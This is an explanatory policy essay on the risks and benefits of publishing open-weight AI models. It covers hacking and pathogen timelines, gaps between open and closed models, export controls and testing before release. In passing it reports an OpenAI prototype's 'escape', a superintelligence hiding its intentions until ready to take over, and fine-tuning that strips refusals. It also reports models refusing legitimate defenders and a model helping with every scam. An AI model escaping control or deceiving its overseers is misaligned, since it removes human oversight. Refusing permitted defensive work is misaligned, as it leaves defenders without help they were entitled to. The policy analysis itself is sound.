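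The signatories also expect many teams to find and fix more flaws than a few could. How much this helps depends on how many of the new teams are attackers. Suppose 50 defending teams and one attacking team search the same software, and each team is equally likely to find any given flaw first. The attackers would find about 2% of the flaws first. If publication raises the numbers to 150 defending teams and 10 attacking ones, that share rises to about 6%. But the teams would also find all the flaws sooner, and attackers can no longer use a flaw once everyone has patched it.

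The letter applies the same reasoning to flaws in the models themselves. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model closely and may discover weaknesses that its developer missed. The developer can use their findings in its next model but can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

Finally, the signatories warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. In the June restrictions, for example, one government decision took two models away from defenders. The signatories add that closed systems can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. In July, insiders may have been slow to notice too. Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's employees began to see signs of the escape only on the weekend of 18 July, after Hugging Face had gone public, but OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally.

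Publishing the prototype's weights would not have prevented the escape, and it would have given everyone a model that could do the same. Defenders can depend less on any one provider by using several and keeping a less capable open-weight model in reserve.

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out that a company's business helps predict its position. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models, whereas Anthropic sells access to models that only it controls. OpenAI and Google also sell mostly closed models, yet both signed.

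### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign the letter, and on 27 July it published a reply by Dario Amodei. He agreed with much of the letter, writing that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good and said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights.

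He mainly objected to the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, and gave biology as his example. A sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, which he thought had been shown by Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. He wanted models tested before release to settle such questions.

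### How long attack and defence take in software

Once a flaw in a program is found, an attacker has to write code that exploits it, while a defender has to write a patch and get it onto every machine that runs the program. Suppose each side takes 20 days to find the flaw and 10 days to write its code, and users take another 30 days to install the patch. The attack is ready on day 30, but the last machine isn't patched until day 60, so some machines are exposed for 30 days.

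If both sides have a model that does the finding and writing ten times as fast, the attack is ready on day 3 and the last machine is safe on day 33. Some machines are still exposed for 30 days because the model doesn't make users install the patch any faster. A defender who got the model 30 days before the attacker could close the gap completely, so for any single flaw, a head start helps the defender more than equal access does.

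Slow patching can be very harmful. WannaCry struck two months after Microsoft had fixed the Windows flaw it exploited, and most of its victims hadn't installed the fix. A model that writes patches faster would not have helped them. Publishing a model also lets attackers start using it to search for new flaws as soon as defenders can.

A developer can, however, help defenders before it publishes a model's weights. In August, Zhipu presented GLM-5.3 as a way to help defenders after flaws turned up in widely used software, including Linux. It offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for their maintainers, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Maintainers can use the scan results without having the weights.

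### How long they take in biology

Design is a small part of the work of making a vaccine, as Covid-19 showed. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. The first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, reached the British public on 8 December, 332 days after the genome was published. An AI model that eliminated the two days of design would have saved less than 1% of that time. Trials and manufacturing took most of the rest.

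Distributing the vaccine took even longer, because it required factories, refrigerators and nurses, while the virus spread without any of them. At the end of 2021, almost two years after scientists published the genome, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even that would be slow against a fast outbreak. If infections doubled every week, 100 cases would become about two million in 100 days, and people would still need to be vaccinated.

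Amodei's comparison understates the attacker's difficulties. A model can shorten the design of a pathogen, but someone still has to make it in a laboratory, and trials with novices have not shown that models help much with that. A fair comparison would count the attacker's months of practical work as well as the defender's. But an attacker needs only one successful batch and no clinical trials, and can prepare in secret before the defender starts responding. As models get better at guiding laboratory work, they can shorten the attacker's preparation far more than the production of billions of doses.

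Besides vaccines, defences against a biological attack include stockpiling masks, monitoring sewage for new viruses and requiring companies to screen DNA orders. Governments can do all of these, ideally before an attack, without a published model that can answer expert questions about virology. The vaccine researchers who need a model with that ability are few enough for a provider to vet. The argument for broad access is therefore much weaker in biology than in software.

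### Research and private data

Hosted access lets researchers study a model's answers. With the weights, they can also examine and alter its internal calculations. They can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, whereas a provider may change or retire a hosted one. Researchers learned how easily fine-tuning removes refusals largely because they had models they could fine-tune themselves.

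Scientists may need the weights of the newest models because some behaviour may appear only in the most capable ones. A closed developer can argue that this need is rare, since scientists can study general mechanisms in weaker open-weight models and a few can be admitted to study the developer's own model. But a developer that chooses who studies its model can leave out its critics. Sending the weights to approved researchers also risks a leak, as happened with LLaMA. A secure facility where outsiders run experiments without taking copies would avoid that risk, but someone other than the developer would have to select them so that critics aren't left out.

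Companies with confidential records want to keep them in-house, as Hugging Face did. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers open models important for analysing sensitive data, for regulated work and for authorised security testing. A provider can promise not to keep a customer's data, or use confidential computing so that its own staff can't read it. But staff who can't see requests can't notice misuse, and a provider can't easily offer complete privacy to a hospital without also offering it to criminals.

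Most work on data that must stay in-house still loses little when weights are withheld. A hospital that wants to summarise patients' notes, for example, can use an open-weight model that is some months behind the best. A bank loses more if it wants to test its defences against the strongest attacks but isn't allowed to let the results leave its building.

### Competition, national independence and concentrated power

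Open weights let companies compete to host and adapt models they could not afford to train. The signatories of the July letter expect this to lower prices and prevent customers from being locked into one provider. Axios notes that abundant open models could reduce profit margins at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that restrictions could raise the cost of access.

Closed developers compete with one another too, and few companies can afford to train a leading model whether or not others publish theirs. A restriction limited to models with dangerous abilities wouldn't affect most of the market, since a firm that uses a model to sort invoices doesn't need one that can find zero-days. Deciding which models count as dangerous is difficult. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warns of regulatory capture, in which large companies could shape safety rules to keep out competitors, according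 to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). A rule based on abilities measured by independent testers would be harder to abuse than one that restricts open weights regardless of ability.

Countries without a leading developer also risk losing access to a withheld model when a foreign government restricts it. The American restrictions in June kept Fable 5 out of service for nearly three weeks. A foreign tax office that relied on it would have had to stop work or find a substitute, whereas a downloaded model would have kept running. AsiaOne reports that Beijing presents its open models as an alternative to dependence on the United States, and that Chinese state media speak of an American "AI Iron Curtain".

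Downloading a model makes a country only partly independent. The country still needs chips, which other governments can refuse to export, and the developer may stop publishing new versions. Using providers from several countries would offer some protection without anyone publishing dangerous weights. A government that can use a downloaded model in its hospitals can also use it in its intelligence agency. In the worked example, publication gives the model to 14 more states, so the benefits to their citizens have to be weighed against what those states might do with it.

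The signatories' broadest worry is that restriction leaves a few companies in control of a critical technology. If AI does a growing share of a country's work, whoever controls the best models could gain great economic and political power. Publishing the weights would only partly spread that power, because the companies with the most chips could run far more copies of the same model than anyone else. Governments can also inspect and regulate a handful of known companies more easily than millions of anonymous users.

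Withholding weights only helps if governments use their powers well and can resist pressure from the companies they regulate. Outsiders with a copy of the weights can check some of what a developer says about its model. When the weights are secret, regulators need their own right to test the model, or they have to rely on the developer's account of what it can do.

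## How long a restriction lasts and what governments can do to extend it

A developer that withholds a model controls only its own copy. Once another developer publishes a model with the same abilities, attackers can download that one instead, and the restriction achieves little from then on.

A restriction fails if even one developer publishes a comparable model. Suppose five companies can each build a model with some dangerous ability, and each independently has an 80% chance of keeping its model closed. The chance that all five do so is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten companies, it falls to about 11%. How long a restriction lasts therefore depends on how quickly other developers catch up and whether any of them publishes.

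### Estimates of the open-closed gap

Epoch AI measures the gap between open-weight and closed models with its Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

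The result depends on what counts as "significantly" better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times from randomly resampled results. It used a lenient test, counting an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. If the open-weight model just had to score higher, the average would be six months. Epoch had previously found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

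A newer estimate of the lag looks shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each model with published weights, he counted the days from the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high to the day the weights were published. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 130. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was 175 days behind.

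Those counts are for the day of publication, when the gap is smallest. The gap then grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears, and by 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Moonshot published the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro 100 days apart. If a new leader appeared every 100 days and started 64 days behind, the gap would average 64 + 50 = 114 days, which is close to Epoch's four months.

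The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a much longer gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, putting the model about eight months behind the frontier. This may overstate the gap for open-weight models in general, because CAISI tested only one model and Moonshot published a strong rival, Kimi K2.6, the same month.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch suggests that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to the public tests.

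Using data from the testing organisation METR, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. This length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, which puts open-weight models about 4.4 months behind, since 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74. For open-weight models it doubles every 3.9 months, so they would catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued. Mozilla has an interest in this result because it campaigns for open software. The trends also may not last, because a follower can learn from the leader only until it catches up.

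For hacking, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the gap was 4 to 7 months, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Its later tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that the gap has stayed about the same since then.

| Estimate | Period | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Combined score, averaged over every day | 4 months; 6 with the stricter test |
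| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of benchmarks | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on one index | 93 days, up from 64 at publication |

These estimates leave out closed models that nobody outside the company can use. Leading laboratories hold back some of their most capable models, so the gap between the best model in existence and the best open-weight model is larger than any figure in the table. A developer estimating how long it can keep a new ability out of circulation needs that larger figure, because that period begins when the model is finished.

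For attackers, though, the gap may be shorter than the one the indices measure. A hacker needs a model that is good enough for one job, whereas an index averages performance across many. Hosted models also refuse some requests, so a criminal may get more help from an open-weight model four months behind than from the leading hosted model. And the indices test only standard versions of models, not versions fine-tuned for a particular purpose.

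### Kimi K3 and Washington's reaction

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. On Arena, a site where people vote between answers from anonymous models, K3 ranked ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) and tied with Sol in the general text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). There was no gap in front-end coding on launch day, although K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's index and further behind in hacking.

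Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 first and promised the weights by 27 July, which left outsiders eleven days to test the model before its release became irreversible. British and American government testers used that time to produce the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they published while the weights were still private. The results were fairly reassuring, but neither government could have made Moonshot wait if the results had been alarming.

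The White House accused Moonshot of distilling an American model. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials suggested they were about to retaliate with export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, and industry campaigned against the idea. Microsoft (2026) organised the July letter, which argued that American leadership depends more on a strong open ecosystem than on any one frontier model.

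Opinion was divided even within companies. OpenAI signed the letter, but Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", Scientific American reported. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that the heads of American labs would have little reason to lobby against open weights unless they saw a serious competitor. According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September.

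### Whether Chinese developers will keep publishing

The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap now depends heavily on the Chinese government's decisions. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights at any time. It let them publish DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently did not consider the risks unacceptable.

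China benefits from publishing model weights because this puts Chinese technology into products around the world and helps Chinese startups attract investment and staff. It may also bring business to Chinese cloud companies. Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised telecommunications equipment that China once sold abroad. That equipment gave Chinese companies a foothold in countries that then needed the rest of the system.

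Webster thinks the Communist Party is more likely to restrict open models because of cyberattacks on Chinese interests than for fear that dissidents will use them. Some observers expect the latter, but he doubts it because people in China still have to pass identity checks and surveillance to reach a large audience online. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness but also for security and control, and Webster thought the government had not yet decided how to balance them.

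China was already showing signs of tightening control. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release. In August, Cheung and Wang (2026) concluded in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that officials were moving towards three tiers. Companies could freely release models with basic abilities, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

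On 16 October, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not access through apps, websites or APIs. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt. One of the ministry's stated aims was to prevent misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own.

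The strictest part of China's draft export controls covers models that few companies would publish anyway. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work. The CNAS commentary *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* still saw the draft as a potential shift in China's long-standing support for open weights. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, but isn't doing so now.

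Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the public consultation was still open, so the proposal didn't stop publication immediately. Companies may also close their models for commercial reasons. According to Epoch's data, Alibaba had already offered Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only as hosted models.

If every Chinese developer stopped publishing, the best new open-weight models would be American. On Raschka's figures for 3 December, the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 93 for K3.1 Pro. Open-weight models would therefore gain new abilities about six months after closed models, rather than about three, at least initially. That would delay weak attackers everywhere, but they would keep the Chinese models they already had.

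### What a few months can buy

A delay reduces harm by giving attackers less time with the model before newer ones replace it, and by giving defenders time to prepare. Suppose that publishing a model in the worked example would add 48,000 units of harm, spread evenly over a year, after which the model no longer matters. A four-month delay prevents 16,000 units. If defenders use those four months to make the remaining attacks a quarter less harmful, they prevent another 8,000.

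Software makers can use such a delay well if they know what to prepare for. AISI treats the delay as advance notice of when a frontier ability will be available without a closed developer's protections. A government that tests closed models can tell companies which attacks to expect from criminals several months later.

Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, which is within the budget of an OC1 amateur. If browser makers had known a few months earlier that a downloadable model could do this, they could have arranged to keep fixes secret for longer or deliver updates sooner.

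A four-month delay helps defenders less in biology. Work on a vaccine can't start until someone has identified the pathogen, so a delay before an unknown attack gives vaccine developers no head start. Governments could use the time to put other defences in place, such as screening of DNA orders, but writing a law and getting companies to comply usually takes longer than four months. Restrictions therefore need to last longest for the abilities that take longest to defend against, but how quickly rival developers catch up doesn't depend on how long those defences take.

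### Export controls on closed models

American policy has changed repeatedly since 2024. In July of that year, NTIA decided not to recommend restrictions on open weights and advised the government to collect evidence so that it could act later if necessary. But the agency saw a risk that rival states would learn from published models. It noted that laboratories had already used the design and training process of Meta's Llama 2 to build models about as good as it, and warned that such work could undercut American controls on chips.

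On 13 January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights, so a company that would have needed a licence to send its weights to a foreign customer could have published them without one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this exemption, which left most open development outside the controls.

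The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025 before enforcing it, and in July its AI Action Plan encouraged developers to publish open-weight models. If the rule had stayed, it would mainly have affected lawful transfers, for example to a data centre abroad, because thieves don't apply for licences. It would also have made theft somewhat harder for criminal groups and smaller states, since fewer copies abroad would mean fewer places to steal one from.

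The threshold might also have missed important models. Epoch roughly estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, which is below the threshold. Epoch puts xAI's Grok 4 well above it, at 5 × 10²⁶, although Grok 4 scored slightly lower than GPT-5 on Epoch's index. A rule based on computing power is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure what an attacker could do with a model.

In a directive of 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even someone inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead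 of to the chips used for training.

For nearly three weeks, this measure kept out every attacker who depended on an account, whatever their resources, but it also kept out defenders. It had no effect on anyone who might have stolen the weights. A rule based on nationality is also badly suited to stopping criminals. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, a hospital's security team in France would have lost access while an American extortionist kept it.

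The directive also helped Anthropic's competitors. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model that any company could run across borders on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 lagged behind the leading American models, so it was no replacement for Fable 5, but nobody could switch it off.

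Khawam argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Controls on weights that people have already downloaded come too late. The decision to publish is a much better chokepoint, because a single company makes it before copies spread. China's October draft comes closer to controlling that decision than the American directive did, because it covers transfers that give foreigners the technology itself and does not restrict hosted access.

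### Chip controls and penalties for distillation

Governments can also try to slow the developers who are catching up. American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy. These controls affect individuals and criminal groups only indirectly, by delaying the models they will later download.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls have reduced Chinese companies' computing resources, but notes that they didn't stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong model that cost far less than its American competitors. Developers need less computing power to catch up with a capability than to reach it first. By Epoch's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the operations used for GPT-5, and the model nearly matched GPT-5's score less than six months after GPT-5 came out.

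Cheung and Wang report that leading Chinese founders believe the shortage of computing power leaves China about two years behind the United States, far longer than any estimate of the gap between Chinese and American models. Better training methods and distillation may make up some of the difference, and tuning models to public tests may make the gap between models look smaller than it is. That gap would probably be even shorter without chip controls, though this can't be tested.

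Chip controls may also encourage publication. Webster notes that a company with few chips finds it hard to serve its users and train its next model at the same time. If it publishes the weights, other companies can serve the users. Moonshot's shortage of capacity after launching K3 gave it good reason to let others host the model. Tighter controls could therefore delay the next Chinese model but make its developer more likely to publish it. The higher chance of publication could matter more than the delay when the goal is to keep a dangerous ability from criminals.

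CNAS (2026) says that Chinese developers get around the controls by smuggling American-designed chips and using data centres in other countries. Enforcement that closed those routes would extend the delay without any new restriction on lawful users of AI.

Penalties for distillation also target rival developers. They would lengthen the gap to the extent that copying has shortened it, but outsiders can't yet measure that effect. To deter copying, a penalty has to make the company lose more than it gains from copying, and the government has to be able to show that the company copied. The accusation about K3 would have been a weak basis for a penalty because officials published no evidence that Moonshot had used Fable's answers. A penalty imposed after a model's weights are published also can't take the model back from anyone who has downloaded it.

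### Bans on using Chinese models

A government could forbid companies to use Chinese open-weight models. CNAS makes a case for restricting them, citing five CAISI reports since January 2025 that found security weaknesses in them and alignment with the Communist Party's views. One DeepSeek model complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. CNAS also argues that Chinese models are displacing American open-source developers.

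Those may be good reasons for a bank or a ministry to avoid a model. But a model that helps with every scam is most dangerous when scammers use it, and they will ignore a ban on its use. The ban would restrict lawful users, including defenders such as Hugging Face, whose investigators turned to GLM-5.2 after American models refused to help. Just Security adds that the spread of Chinese models is much harder to contain than that of physical goods.

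A ban could slow attackers indirectly by cutting the revenue of companies that publish model weights. But publication brings in little direct revenue, and American customers are only part of the market.

Rules for companies that host models would affect criminals more. Most people can use a model as large as Kimi K3 only through such a company. If hosting companies had to verify their customers and act on signs of misuse, amateurs would lose the easiest way to use the largest models. Amateurs could still try hosts in other countries, and a criminal syndicate could rent chips and run the model itself. But the rules would delay the least capable attackers and, unlike a ban, leave the model available to legitimate companies.

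### Tests and tiers before publication

Testing before release gives a government its last chance to keep an open-weight model from every class of attacker. A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that the government's risk review should cover them and that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also asked for tests before release in his reply to the July letter.

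A test delays attackers only if a bad result can stop publication. It also has to cover the model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI's test of gpt-oss did. Mandatory testing adds a few weeks to the gap even when the model passes. This is a small benefit, but defenders could use the time if they were given access first.

National testing rules don't apply to foreign developers who publish from abroad, so an agreement between the United States and China would be more valuable than a stricter rule in either country. In September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI, according to AsiaOne. They might find it easier to agree on withholding help with pathogens than help with hacking, because a pandemic would hurt both countries, whereas both have intelligence agencies that use hacking tools.

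The European Union's AI Act exempts developers who publish a model under a free and open licence from some documentation requirements, unless the model poses "systemic risk". Developers of models that pose such a risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Act doesn't ban these developers from publishing the weights.

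The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 all used fewer, so they would keep the exemption unless the European Commission designated them individually. Kimi K3 is larger and would exceed the threshold if Moonshot trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens, since training takes about six operations per active parameter per token and K3 uses about 104 billion parameters per token.

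Where the duties apply, they bind companies that offer models in Europe. These duties can improve what a developer publishes, but a criminal can download a version that doesn't meet them.

Under tiered release, a government would choose the form of access to each model according to how dangerous it is. *Beyond the Binary* combines tiers with investment in technical safeguards and in preparing society for more capable models, and the three tiers that Cheung and Wang describe in China are similar. For a dangerous ability, a government could require the order Zhipu chose for GLM-5.3, in which vetted defenders get access first and the weights are published last. Tiered release delays criminals and individuals more when delay is more useful, and leaves harmless models free for everyone. It depends on testers putting each model in the right tier, since a model placed too low can't be restricted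 after its weights are published.

A law that shielded open developers from lawsuits over other people's misuse would shorten restrictions for every class of attacker, because it would make publication more attractive. It would also help small companies and universities that couldn't afford a trial. A government could limit the effect on restrictions by protecting only developers who had tested their models against hostile fine-tuning and published the results. Developers would then have a reason to test, since those who didn't could still be sued.

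### Waiting for the first serious harm

Some people who worry about advanced AI would not restrict open weights yet. Scott Alexander argues for this position in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). He doubts that open weights will be sustainable in the long run, but he would wait until that is clear rather than use up political influence on a ban now.

Alexander argues that the public resists paying to prevent a disaster, then demands strong government action after the first one. This makes campaigning for early action difficult, and he thinks it is worthwhile only when a warning would come too late. He thinks a superintelligent AI taking over the world is such a case, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready.

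He thinks misuse of open weights is different because governments would have some warning. If criminals used them for hacking, the damage might run to billions of dollars, but governments would act long before the internet collapsed. Biological attacks worry him more. But most attempts fail, and the median death toll in the non-state incidents he looked up is zero. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so he expects a small attack to provoke a ban before a huge one becomes possible.

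Alexander raises the main objection himself. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the point where AI doubles the effect of an attack and the point where it multiplies it by a thousand. Suppose that period lasts one year, and that attempts are independent and occur on average once every two years. The chance of no attempt in that year, and so no warning, is *e*^−0.5, or about 61%. Alexander expects AI to increase the number of attempts. At two a year, the chance of no warning falls to about 14%. He also thinks hacking alone would be enough to alarm governments.

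Alexander expects governments to panic and prohibit everything if a published model causes harm that serves as a warning. A ban could stop the next release, but attackers would keep every model already published, including the one that caused the harm. The ban would also have to cover other countries, because an American ban wouldn't bind a Chinese developer, or vice versa.

Whether this matters depends on how the danger of an old model changes over time. In hacking, the danger should fall as defenders patch the flaws the model can find, so waiting is a reasonable risk there, although it would leave the first victims unprotected. In biology, the danger could grow even after a ban, because a model's knowledge of pathogens goes out of date slowly and more people can afford to run the model every year.

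Alexander's political point still holds, because a government that tried to ban all open weights in 2026 would face opposition from the companies that signed the July letter and might fail. It could instead decide in advance which test results would stop a developer from publishing a model. For pathogens, such a rule could take effect before the first attack and affect very few open-weight models. But it would require agreement on the tests before anyone had been harmed, when Alexander expects the public to be least willing to accept the downsides.
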